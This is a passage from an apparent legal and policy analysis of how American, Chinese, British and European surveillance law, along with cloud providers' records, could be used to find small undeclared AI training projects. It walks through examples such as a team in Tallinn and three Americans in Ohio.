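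Even a project within the definition has to fit a certification that the court has approved. For years the government publicly acknowledged three certifications, covering foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, and weapons proliferation. A state laboratory falls under the first, but a private start-up may fall under none of them. The government might fill that gap as it did for drugs. Congress changed the definition in April 2024, and the court approved a drug certification almost a year later, on 9 April 2025. A similar certification for AI might not need an amendment if the court accepted the broad reading of foreign territory, but an amendment would make the certification legally safer.

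Joining a treaty like the draft by Scher and colleagues would also strengthen the United States government's case, because information about breaches abroad would then relate directly to foreign affairs, whether the offender was a government ministry or a small private group. Section 702 would still not permit the government to target Americans in the United States.

### Projects inside the United States

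Suppose that three Americans in Ohio buy sixteen chips, tell nobody and spend six months training a model with their own money. The government cannot target them under Section 702 because they are US persons and are in the United States, either of which is enough to rule it out. An individual FISA order would require probable cause that they are a foreign power or agents of one, and nothing suggests that they are. These limits would apply even if their model were more worrying than anything the engineer in Tallinn is doing.

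In 1972, the Supreme Court held in the *Keith* case that surveillance of domestic threats to national security requires a warrant under the Fourth Amendment. It left open the rule for foreign powers and their agents, which Congress addressed in FISA six years later. The Court also suggested that Congress could set a different standard for domestic security than for ordinary crime. Congress has never done so, but it could if it became worried about secret AI projects at home.

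Less tidy cases turn on FISA's definition of a US person, which includes permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States:

- The Estonian student in Boston is not a US person, but Section 702 does not apply to anyone inside the country. An agency would need an individual order and evidence that the student works for a foreign power. An ordinary private employer in Tallinn would not count as one.
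- A founder who lives abroad and registers a company in Delaware remains a possible target under Section 702. The company does not, because it is a US person. Analysts could collect from the founder's own account for the intelligence it contained, but they could not use it as a pretext for watching the company.
- An informal group is a US person if a substantial number of its members are citizens or permanent residents. A volunteer training run with participants on several continents, like INTELLECT-1, might qualify. Agencies could still target individual foreign members abroad.

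Section 702 also does not allow targeting an American who runs a project abroad. Sections 703 and 704 of FISA required an individual court order for that, again with probable cause that the American was a foreign power or an agent, officer, or employee of one.

The three Americans in Ohio are equally hard to investigate under criminal law, the remaining option. A search warrant requires probable cause to believe that a particular place or account holds evidence of a particular crime. Training an AI model is not in itself a federal crime, nor is owning sixteen chips or keeping quiet about them. An investigator who told a magistrate only that a group appeared to be training a powerful model would therefore not have shown probable cause.

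A warrant would have to rest on some other offence. The group might have stolen a company's model weights, which could be theft of trade secrets. It might be sending restricted chips abroad, hiding payments from a sanctioned government, or running its training on cloud accounts it had broken into. The search would be limited to evidence of that offence, although the evidence could reveal a good deal about the model. Agents who suspected stolen weights would need to examine the files on the servers, while those investigating chip exports might need little more than invoices and shipping papers.

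Other kinds of criminal process have the same limit. A court can order a provider to disclose records such as login times if specific facts suggest that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. A wiretap on live messages requires probable cause of a crime on a list of serious offenses, and investigators must show that ordinary methods have failed or would probably fail. A warrant has an advantage over Section 702 because it can be used whatever the target's nationality. If there is evidence of a crime, an American provider may have to hand over an American's or a foreigner's account, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018 this applies even when the data is on a server abroad.

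A law that required a licence for large training runs, with criminal penalties, would change this. Unusual purchases or a long series of chip rentals could then be evidence of an offence. Legislators would still have to choose a threshold, and projects below it would remain lawful, as the one in Ohio is now.

### Data centres and their landlords

The government can issue Section 702 directives only to an "electronic communication service provider". The original definition covered telephone companies, email services, cloud storage and other communication services with access to messages in transit or in storage. In 2022 an unnamed company challenged a directive, arguing that it was none of these. The surveillance court agreed, and its court of review upheld the decision in 2023. Both published opinions are heavily redacted, but press reports described the company as a data centre business.

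Congress reversed the result in April 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The act expanded the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications, even if the provider has no access to the communications themselves. A firm that rents out rack space, electricity and cooling, and never touches its customers' data, now fits the definition.

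Critics think the wording goes much further. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the Act lets the government compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations. Many businesses, including office landlords and maintenance contractors, have physical access to a router or a server. The Justice Department said in 2024 that it would apply the new words only to the type of provider in the court dispute. A later administration could change this policy, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the department follows it because the type of provider is still classified.

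The text excludes organisations that serve primarily as hotels or similar lodgings, dwellings, community facilities, or places that serve food. It does not exclude office buildings, warehouses or data centres. A court could infer that Congress meant to include whatever it did not exclude, but the organisation must still be a "service provider". A landlord who manages a building's network fits that term far better than one who only holds a spare key. Oddly, a small AI project's server might bring its landlord within the definition if it is in a rented office, but not if it is in a rented flat.

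The 2024 change widened the definition of who can be required to help with surveillance, but not who can be targeted. A landlord still has no duty under Section 702 to help spy on American tenants, because the law does not allow Americans to be targeted. The change does affect a team abroad that keeps its own machines in an American data centre. Before 2024, the data centre could argue that it was not covered because it provided space rather than communications services. Now a directive could require it to help an agency reach the machines, whether or not the agency could read what is on them.

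An individual FISA order or a criminal wiretap order could already direct a landlord or custodian to assist, but only after a judge had found probable cause about the particular target. The 2024 wording may extend that obligation to targets whom no judge has considered.

### Americans' messages and the *Hasbajrami* case

Surveillance that starts abroad may well lead to an American. For example, a targeted engineer in Tallinn might write to a chip broker in Texas, and an analyst might then want to search other targets' messages for the broker's name. The agency has already collected these messages lawfully. The main constitutional dispute about Section 702 is whether it needs a warrant to search them for an American's name.

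The leading case concerns Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident. Federal agents arrested him in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan, and he pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. Prosecutors revealed only after he was in prison that some of their evidence was derived from earlier, warrantless collection under Section 702. The court let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence. He pleaded guilty again, keeping the right to appeal.

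The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, ruled in 2019 that the original collection was lawful. Agencies that are properly watching a foreigner do not need a warrant when an American turns up in the correspondence. But the court treated a later search of the collected data for the American as a separate event that must itself be reasonable. One of its concerns was that an enormous database that can be searched without any particular suspicion begins to resemble a general warrant. The record contained too little about the actual searches to determine whether they were reasonable, so the court sent the case back to the trial court.

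In *U.S. v. Hasbajrami*, an opinion filed on 21 January 2025, the federal district court in Brooklyn held that those searches had required a warrant. It was the first court to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026). The government relied on an exception for foreign intelligence, which applies only if the surveillance serves a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement and a warrant is likely to obstruct the government's work. Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall found that the first condition was met but the second was not, because the searches had gone on for months and nothing showed that waiting for a judge's approval would have done any harm.

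Hasbajrami still failed to get the evidence excluded. Evidence gathered in good faith can usually be used at trial, and the agents had followed rules that the surveillance court had approved and could not have known that a judge would later require a warrant. The Second Circuit heard a second appeal on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation. No decision had been reported by early December.

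The ruling conflicts with the surveillance court's view, in a 2024 decision, that the searches need no warrant. A victory for Hasbajrami would not automatically change that court's rules. The Congressional Research Service points out that agencies might continue to search without warrants while trial courts in the Second Circuit excluded what they found. Exclusion is a serious problem for a prosecutor but a minor one for an agency that wants to know what a project is building and never expects to take anyone to court.

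A true warrant requirement, by contrast, would severely hinder a search for AI projects. The government's general objection is that agencies often search for an American's name at the start of an inquiry, before they have probable cause. In a search for AI projects, they could lack it permanently. The chip broker in Texas may have committed no crime and may work for no foreign power, in which case further investigation would never produce grounds for a warrant. Supporters would answer that the requirement is meant to stop the government from reading an American's private messages without such grounds.

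### The lapse of 2026 and what follows it

The 2024 Act authorized Section 702 only until 20 April 2026. On 18 April, President Trump signed an extension to 30 April, as CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension* reports. The House passed a three-year renewal on 29 April by 235 votes to 191, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The bill increased penalties for abuse, but the Senate had not agreed to it. The next day, both chambers approved a six-week extension, and Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) gives the new deadline as 12 June.

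Congress did not extend the law a third time. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and political ally, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily, and Sledge reports that Democratic support for the law collapsed. Members of both parties voted down another temporary measure, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Three days after the law lapsed, Viviani reported in *Trump won't back FISA renewal unless Save America Act passed too* (2026) that the President had tied renewal to an unrelated elections bill.

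The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the lapse repealed all of FISA's Title VII, not just Section 702, apart from orders and directives already in force. The repealed sections include those that required a court order to spy on Americans abroad. Once the remaining orders expire, the main protection for an American developer in Tallinn will be an older rule in Executive Order 12333, which requires the Attorney General, rather than a judge, to find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

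Providers must still comply with existing directives, and the law still protects them from customers' lawsuits. A company that argued its duty ended with the statute would face a contrary precedent. An earlier surveillance law expired in February 2008 while Yahoo was resisting a directive under it. The surveillance court held that the directive remained in force and that the court could still enforce it, because Congress had written a similar transition rule. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that advocates on all sides expected new challenges to fail, though some lawmakers feared that companies might stop supplying data while the courts considered them.

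The heads of national intelligence, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress in November to restore Section 702. The government says more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office. More than 25 civil society groups oppose the plan and want a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November.

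Among the bills that the Congressional Research Service describes, H.R. 8035 would extend the old law unchanged. S. 3893 would require warrants and narrow the definition of a provider, which could put some data centres out of the law's reach again. None of the changes the Service describes would add AI to the definition of foreign intelligence.

If Congress passes nothing by 17 March 2027, agencies will generally need an individual FISA order for each target whose messages they want from an American company. A narrow exception lets the Attorney General approve surveillance without a court, but only of channels that foreign powers use exclusively or technical signals from property they openly control, so it would not cover a start-up's email. In June, the Republican chairs of two Senate committees asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap, if necessary. Such an order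 could direct the agencies to collect more abroad, but forcing an American company to help would normally take a statute or a court order.

The agency could still collect from state laboratories, with more paperwork, because a judge can find that they belong to a foreign power. It could not get an individual FISA order or a criminal warrant for the private team in Tallinn, even if all of the team's email passed through an American company, because no foreign government directs the team and it has broken no law. The agency would have to intercept the team's traffic abroad, break into its machines, or ask the Estonian authorities to use their own law.

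## Chinese, British and European law

Other governments could look for small AI projects under very different rules. American law offers almost no way to monitor the three Americans training a model in Ohio. If they lived in Hangzhou, the police could order local companies to hand over their data on national security grounds. In Leeds, a minister could authorise agencies to read their email on the same grounds if a judge agreed. The European Convention on Human Rights binds both Britain and Estonia, so it also protects the private team in Tallinn.

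### The text of China's National Intelligence Law

The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017, amended April 2018) is China's first public statute on its spy services. It gives powers to the intelligence arms of the state security organs, the police and the military without naming any agency.

Article 7, the best-known provision, obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the agencies ask organisations and citizens for necessary help. The verb translated here as "ask", *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "require", and translators differ on which to use.

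Article 10 allows the agencies to use any necessary methods, inside China and abroad. Article 15 permits "technical reconnaissance", a term that covers phone tapping and network monitoring. The agencies need strict approval for it, but the law leaves the procedure to other state rules and mentions no judge. Under Article 16, officers with the right papers may enter restricted places, question people, and examine or take files, materials and objects, so keeping servers in a locked room would do little to protect a small project. Article 17 lets them requisition buildings and communications equipment and, if necessary, install their own devices.

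Several articles limit these powers. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect people's legitimate interests. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets, and Article 31 provides for punishing those who do. Article 27 lets anyone report an abuse and requires the authorities to investigate and reply. But the law does not create a court where a company could contest a request before complying.

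Under Articles 28 and 29, a person who obstructs intelligence work or leaks secrets about it may face dismissal, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and prosecution if the conduct is a crime. No article sets a penalty for simply failing to give the support that Article 7 requires.

### The dispute over Article 7

Many Western officials and analysts read Article 7 as an enforceable duty on any Chinese company or citizen. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, described the law's obligations as ill-defined and open-ended, and argued that it shifted citizens' duties from guarding against foreign spies to helping Chinese ones. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese employees of American firms to assist its intelligence services. Those employees would include a Chinese engineer at an American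 AI company's Beijing office.

The duty may also extend abroad. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's National China Centre, concludes that it applies to Chinese citizens wherever they live. China does not recognise dual nationality, so it still regards a Chinese engineer as a citizen if they acquire a second passport without giving up the first. The law covers a foreign firm's Chinese subsidiary but not its parent abroad. It may well cover a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiaries, since nothing in the text stops the parent company from instructing them to cooperate.

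The telecoms company Huawei disputed this. In 2018 it submitted an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that the law's territorial jurisdiction did not extend to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling reached a different view in 2019, though it worked from an English translation and did not try to interpret the statute as a Chinese court would. Neither opinion binds Chinese agencies, and Huawei had an obvious interest in the conclusion of the one it submitted.

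Jeremy Daum, an American scholar of Chinese law who founded the translation site China Law Translate, defends a narrower reading in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024). He doubts that Article 7 was meant to make people gather or share information. He points out that it has no enforcement mechanism of its own, that the law's penalties apply to obstruction, and that the words "in accordance with the law" make other statutes apply, such as the one on personal data. The law doesn't define intelligence. The best indication of what it means by the term is Article 11, which tells the agencies to collect information on conduct that harms China's security or interests and involves foreigners, whether they act themselves, direct or fund others, or collude with people in China.

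The law's reach depends largely on how far Article 11 limits the other articles. If Article 11 defines intelligence work, the agencies could invoke Article 7 against a laboratory with a foreign sponsor but not against a small group in Hangzhou without one. Article 2 suggests a wider scope, because it says intelligence work should inform major national decisions and protect economic and social development. That could easily include knowing who is close to a breakthrough in AI. It is also unclear whether a flat refusal counts as obstruction. An agency could plausibly argue that it does, since the refusal may be all that keeps it from the data.

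Daum's is the more careful reading of Article 7 itself, but it gives little comfort to a company that receives a request. He acknowledges that a direct request from the police or state security would be hard to resist, whatever the article means.

### Duties with fines attached

Two less famous laws matter more for a cloud provider in China. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, gives the text in force since 1 January 2026. Article 30 requires network operators to give technical support and assistance to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. Article 70, included in a version published by Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2026), sets the penalty for refusing. The authorities first order the company to comply. If it still refuses, or if the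 case is serious, they fine it 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, about $7,000 to $74,000, and fine the responsible managers up to 100,000 yuan each.

The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) imposes a similar duty for data. Under Article 35, police and state security agencies that need data for national security or a criminal investigation must go through strict approval, and the organisations and individuals concerned must then cooperate. Article 48 sets the same range of fines for those who refuse. These provisions address Daum's point about enforcement for most of the records that a search for an AI project would need, and they apply whether or not there is a foreign connection.

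Article 36 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval. A company that does so faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million yuan and the loss of its licence if the consequences are serious. The 5 million yuan maximum is ten times the maximum fine for refusing to help the Chinese police.

An American warrant for a training log stored in Shanghai would force the provider to break either American or Chinese law. Article 36 does not mention foreign intelligence agencies, but a company that helped one would risk prosecution for espionage. According to NCSC, China's revised counter-espionage law covers any documents, data or materials related to national security interests, a phrase the law does not define.

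Article 36 directs the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests according to international agreements that China has joined, so a treaty on AI could specify which records they must share. Without such a treaty, an outside government that suspected a small project in China would have to rely on covert collection or on what Beijing chose to disclose.

### Refusal in practice

A fine of $74,000 would mean little to a large cloud company, so it cannot be the main reason to comply. Carlsson attributes compliance to the distribution of power and to custom. China's courts are part of the party-state, and a company that defied the security services could not count on an independent judge. In Carlsson's view, the 2017 law therefore changed little for Chinese citizens, who already had to cooperate. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's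 intelligence service, describes the law as the first official authorisation of intelligence work in the People's Republic.

Two documented cases from before 2017 support this view, since neither needed Article 7. In 2004 the Beijing State Security Bureau demanded records from Yahoo's Chinese business about an email account belonging to the journalist Shi Tao. The login records linked the account to Shi's newspaper office, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for leaking state secrets. This metadata was enough to connect a person to an anonymous message, and an agency would want a cloud provider's login records for the same purpose. In 2018 American prosecutors alleged that Chinese intelligence officers had worked with two Chinese employees in the Suzhou office of a French aerospace company, one of whom planted malicious software on a company laptop in 2014.

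There is less evidence about data on foreign users. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, admitted in December 2022 that employees had improperly obtained data on American journalists while trying to find the source of leaks. The incident showed that staff could access such data, but the company was acting for itself, without a government order. No well-known public case shows a Chinese agency using Article 7 to force a company to hand over data it held abroad. The article's secrecy rule makes such a case unlikely to become public, so the lack of one is weak evidence either way.

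The United States and Britain, like China, can compel companies to help their spies in secret. The United States can do so under Section 702, among other laws. DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, therefore overstates the legal difference when it calls the Chinese government's legal and extra-legal power over companies based in China unique. China differs in how little a company can do about an order it thinks unlawful. Yahoo was able to challenge an American surveillance directive in court, although it lost, while a Chinese company has no comparable court to turn to.

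### What Chinese law adds to a search

Chinese agencies looking for a domestic AI project would start with better records than most agencies have. Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep relevant logs for at least six months, about as long as sixteen H100s would need for a run of 10²³ FLOP. Article 26 requires companies that provide internet access, phone lines, domain names or messaging to verify their customers' identities. An agency that saw suspicious traffic could often get a name from the access provider without tracing a chain of false accounts.

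The law also covers a project that uses only its own computers. It defines a network as a system of computers and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges or processes information, and a network operator as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. Read literally, that includes the owner of two connected servers, who would have to keep logs and help the police on request, and could be fined for refusing. Officials may never have applied the definition to anything so small.

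Article 20, which the legislature added in 2025, commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It states policy and does not require anyone to register a training run. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt organisations that only do research and development. A team could train a model privately for months without having to declare it under those rules.

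Under Article 32, information that cyberspace regulators and other departments obtain while protecting cybersecurity may be used only for that purpose. Strictly applied, this rule would stop an inspector checking a company's defences from passing its logs to colleagues searching for AI developers. But those colleagues could demand the same logs under Article 30, so the rule has little practical effect.

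For targets outside China, much depends on where the data is stored. If the team in Tallinn rents chips from a Chinese cloud company and the servers are in mainland China, the police can demand the data under Article 35 whatever the customer's nationality. If the servers are in Frankfurt, Chinese agencies might go through the parent company, which could then have to choose between Chinese instructions and European privacy law. CSET notes that these provisions treat Hong Kong as part of China but outside the territory where the law applies.

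China has also extended its claims over conduct abroad. The old Cybersecurity Law covered foreign attacks on China's critical infrastructure, and the amended one covers any overseas conduct that harms China's cybersecurity, according to the Library of Congress (2026). In serious cases the authorities can freeze assets. The Data Security Law also covers data handling outside the mainland that harms China's security or public interest, according to DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China*. Training a model in Tallinn would not obviously fall under either law. These provisions also would not help China find the team, because they concern liability for harm and give Chinese officers no way to make an Estonian company cooperate.

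### Britain's Investigatory Powers Act

Britain's agencies also have broad powers, but they need outside approval to use them. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* separates targeted warrants, which concern particular people, organisations or places, from bulk warrants, which permit large-scale collection before anyone has picked a target. It covers interception and equipment interference, its term for network exploitation and other covert access to devices.

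A bulk interception warrant must mainly target messages sent or received by people outside the British Islands (the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man). The warrant must be necessary for national security, but it can also be used to fight serious crime, or to protect economic well-being where that affects national security. Gathering evidence for a trial cannot be its only purpose.

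Approval takes two steps, which officials call the double lock. A Secretary of State, a senior minister, must personally decide that the warrant is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must then approve that decision. The Commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, checking whether the minister acted lawfully and reasonably, and must do so with enough care to protect privacy. A Commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister can then appeal to the head of the Commissioners. A bulk warrant lasts six months unless the minister renews it with a Commissioner's approval.

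Each warrant also lists the operational purposes for which analysts may examine the material. A purpose must be more detailed than "national security", and a minister must approve it before the agencies add it to their master list. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee receives the list every three months, and the Prime Minister reviews it at least once a year. The list is secret, so outsiders do not know whether it mentions AI. If it does not, a minister could add "identifying undeclared development of advanced AI" without going to Parliament. The American government might have to ask Congress to change a definition to get the same certainty.

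A warrant may include every purpose on the list, which weakens the safeguard. The Act also permits a bulk tap to pick up other messages along with the ones it is meant for, including messages between people in Britain. Analysts need a separate targeted warrant to read the content of messages from someone they know to be in the British Islands. The equivalent American protection depends on nationality as well as location, so British law protects a British citizen in Tallinn less than FISA has protected an American there. Britain's rule also does not apply to metadata, and a search for unusual traffic between training sites would mostly use metadata.

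The three friends in Leeds would be legitimate subjects for a targeted warrant if a minister considered it necessary for national security. The minister need not show that they have committed a crime or work for a foreign power. The Act does not define national security, and British courts usually give ministers wide latitude in judging it. The obstacle would be proportionality. A Commissioner might approve a warrant against a team with stolen weights and a stated interest in pathogens, but reject one against a team that had only bought sixteen chips.

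The rules for equipment interference are similar. A targeted warrant can name a person, an organisation, a place or a group with a common purpose, and the last category could cover a loose team of volunteers. The main purpose of a bulk warrant must be to obtain information from overseas. Both kinds of warrant need the double lock when an intelligence agency applies. The Act generally keeps intercepted messages out of British trials, but prosecutors can use material obtained through equipment interference.

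British agencies can seek help from companies abroad. Before issuing a bulk interception warrant likely to need such help, the minister must consult the foreign operator and consider the benefits, the number of users, the technical feasibility and the cost. A separate power lets ministers require companies to maintain the technical ability to comply, and the government reportedly used it in 2025 against Apple's encrypted backups.

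### The amendments of 2024

The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 made it easier to search internet connection records for unknown targets. These records show which online services a device contacted but not what its user did there, and officials can order internet providers to keep them for up to a year. Before the Act, investigators generally had to know which service an unknown person had used, and when, to identify them. The intelligence agencies and the National Crime Agency can now ask which people used one or more named services during a chosen period.

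For example, an agency could ask which British connections had, over three months, contacted both a particular chip-rental company and a site that hosts model weights. This search needs no selector, but the agency would have to show that such a broad request was necessary and proportionate, which may be hard when nearly everyone in the results is innocent.

Another change gives the agencies a lighter procedure for some large datasets about people who are mostly of no interest to them. It applies where people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy in the data. A Judicial Commissioner approves a category of such datasets, and the agency can then authorise individual ones within it. Published research papers, public code and professional profiles might qualify, and these are natural places to look for people with the skills to train a model.

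The amendments also let ministers require certain companies to give notice before they change their services in ways that could reduce the agencies' access. A company that challenges some kinds of order must leave the relevant systems unchanged while the government reviews the order. Technology companies objected that this could delay security improvements for users everywhere. For a search, these rules preserve existing access, but they do not help with a project whose data no company holds.

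### Safeguards from the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights set the main standard for bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. Campaign groups and journalists brought the case after Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of British and American surveillance in 2013. The Court's Grand Chamber ruled on 25 May 2021, considering the law in force before the 2016 Act. Under that earlier law, a minister alone approved bulk warrants.

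The judges accepted that a state may use bulk interception to find threats it does not yet know about. They did not require reasonable suspicion against each person whose messages an agency collects, since that requirement would defeat the purpose. But they found that the intrusion grows as the work proceeds, from collection, through searches with selectors and reading by analysts, to storage and sharing of the results. The state must therefore provide what the Court called "end-to-end safeguards".

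The domestic law must set out:

- the grounds for bulk interception, and the circumstances in which an agency may intercept a person's messages;
- the procedure for authorising it;
- how analysts select, examine and use the material;
- the precautions for sharing it with others;
- how long interception and storage may last, and when the agency must destroy the material;
- how an independent body supervises the work, and how another review can take place afterwards, with power to act on breaches in each case.

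The Court found that Britain's old system violated the right to privacy for three reasons. No body independent of the government approved the warrants. The warrant applications did not describe the categories of selectors analysts would use. Analysts could also use selectors linked to identifiable people without prior internal approval. The Court separately found that the system did not adequately protect journalists' confidential material.

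The double lock largely fixes the first fault. On the second, the 2016 Act's rules on the contents of a bulk warrant require operational purposes but do not mention categories of selectors, so compliance depends on codes of practice and on what the agencies tell the Commissioners. An AI search would fit this arrangement poorly, because an agency looking for two-way exchanges of 20 GB every 40 minutes would be searching for a pattern, and its application would contain no email address or phone number. The Court did not accept that metadata is necessarily less intrusive than content, and it expected similar safeguards for both. A pattern search would therefore still need a stated purpose, approval and independent supervision.

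The European Convention on Human Rights can also protect people outside Britain from British surveillance. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the Court upheld a complaint from two men who lived abroad, reasoning that the interference with their privacy happened where British agencies intercepted and examined the messages. The engineer in Tallinn or the Americans in Ohio could therefore rely on the Convention if British analysts examined their traffic in Britain. The position is less clear when an agency breaks into a computer abroad and does all the work there.

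A person who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal without first proving that it took place. A small AI team would seldom know it had reason to complain, so the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors, who can examine the agencies' records without a complaint, are probably the more useful check.

If American officials asked Estonia for help, Estonian agencies would also have to comply with the Convention. European Union law, which no longer binds Britain, would limit them further. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that a member state may not make communications companies hand over everyone's traffic and location data to its intelligence agencies. In a related judgment the same day, the court allowed states to order companies to keep such data for a limited time when there is a serious threat to national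 security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. Secret AI development might one day meet that test, but a government would need more than a general fear of what small teams could build. The EU's rules on electronic evidence, which let prosecutors order data from providers in other member states, apply only to criminal cases.

The table compares the Chinese and British powers with the Strasbourg standard for bulk interception.

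| System | Possible targets | Approval | Reach abroad | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, National Intelligence Law | No fixed list; Article 11 emphasises threats with a foreign link | The agencies, under state rules; no judge named | Operations anywhere; citizens abroad and arguably foreign subsidiaries | No independent court or inspector; complaints go to the authorities |
| China, cybersecurity and data laws | Anyone whose data police or state security need for national security or a criminal case | Strict internal approval for data requests; no judge named | Mainly data and networks in mainland China, with claims over harmful conduct elsewhere | No independent body that supervises these requests |
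| Britain, bulk warrants | Mainly people outside the British Islands | A minister, then a Judicial Commissioner | Overseas communications and equipment; some duties on foreign companies | Commissioner's inspections, a tribunal, and the Strasbourg court |
| Britain, targeted warrants | Anyone, if necessary and proportionate for national security or another legal ground | For intelligence agencies, a minister and then a Judicial Commissioner | People and equipment in Britain or abroad | The same bodies as for bulk warrants |
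| European Convention, bulk interception | Set by national law, which must state the grounds | A body independent of the government | Protects people abroad if the interception and examination happen in a member state | Required both during the work and afterwards |

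## Obtaining data from cloud providers

If the team in Tallinn rents its chips, the cloud provider has a customer name, payment records and a log of every hour of use, and it stores the team's files on its disks. An agency that knows which account to ask about can therefore learn a great deal from one company.

### What the provider knows about a customer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) includes an early survey of these records, based on the privacy policies of large providers, such as Amazon and Google, and smaller ones, such as Lambda Labs, and on interviews with companies of both kinds. The paper's proposal is for cloud companies to do for AI roughly what banks do against money laundering: keep records, check customers and refuse service to those who break the rules. The table applies the survey's findings to a project that rents sixteen H100s.

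| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? | What it shows about the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, card details, IP addresses, devices, times of access | Yes | Often | Who pays and where they log in, if the details are true |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all | The largest training run that was possible |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, at a cost in speed | Whether the machines work steadily and together |
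| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, at a cost in speed | Whether the work looks like training |
| Code, data and model settings | Not without inspecting the work | Sometimes, with encryption | What the model is and what it is for |

The bill is the most reliable of these records because the provider writes it. If the invoices show sixteen H100s rented for six months, an investigator could rule out a training run larger than 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP on that account from the invoices alone, because that is the most those chips could do at peak speed. The real figure would be nearer 10²³. But invoices can't show whether the chips were used to train a model, answer customers' questions or render a film.

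Technical records can help identify which customers are training AI models. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between servers and little traffic to the outside internet. A small run could look much the same but with fewer chips. If the Tallinn team trained a model the size of INTELLECT-2 from published weights, the provider's network records might show a large download, weeks of little outside traffic and then a transfer of about 62 GB.

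An ordinary firm that adapts a published model to answer its customers' emails would produce the same record. Heim and colleagues avoid this problem by filtering first by size, which lets providers ignore the vast majority of their customers, including one with sixteen chips.

Telling the two apart would require looking at the code and data, which providers do not normally keep or inspect. This is mostly because of how they design and run their services, and it doesn't prevent a court from ordering them to hand over the files. On an ordinary rented server, the provider can usually copy the storage even if its rules forbid staff to look inside. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by protecting data from the provider itself.

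### From the order to the delivery

Suppose American prosecutors have evidence that the Tallinn team is working from weights stolen from a California company, and that the team rents its chips from an American provider. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets out what data the prosecutors can demand from the provider and how much they must show to get each kind.

Prosecutors would probably start with a preservation request, a letter that doesn't need a judge's approval. It requires the provider to keep for 90 days whatever data it already has on the account, and prosecutors can extend that by another 90. Speed matters more than with email, because providers generally wipe a rented server's local disks soon after the rental ends.

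Investigators can use a subpoena to obtain basic account records without a judge's prior approval. These include the customer's name and address, connection times, IP addresses, type of service and means of payment. They might lead investigators to a bank account and a second person's home internet connection before anyone has read the customer's files. More detailed logs require a court order.

The prosecutors need a warrant for the files themselves. It goes to the provider's legal department, where staff check that a court with jurisdiction issued it, match it to an account and identify the systems that hold the material it describes. They can challenge the warrant in court or ask the prosecutors to narrow it. Engineers then copy the disks, stored files and logs, and the company sends the copies online or on an encrypted drive, with a signed statement that helps the prosecutors use them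 at trial. This can take days or weeks.

After the provider hands over the data, agents search it on their own computers. They could compare the team's model weights with the stolen ones, because a model's weights usually stay measurably close to their starting values after light further training. Meanwhile, a judge can forbid the provider from telling the customer, though Justice Department policy generally limits such secrecy orders to a year.

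A warrant of this kind captures the account as it stood when the provider copied it. Investigators need separate authority to follow the work as it continues. A court order for the metadata of live traffic lasts up to 60 days, and a wiretap order for content lasts up to 30 days. A judge can renew either order.

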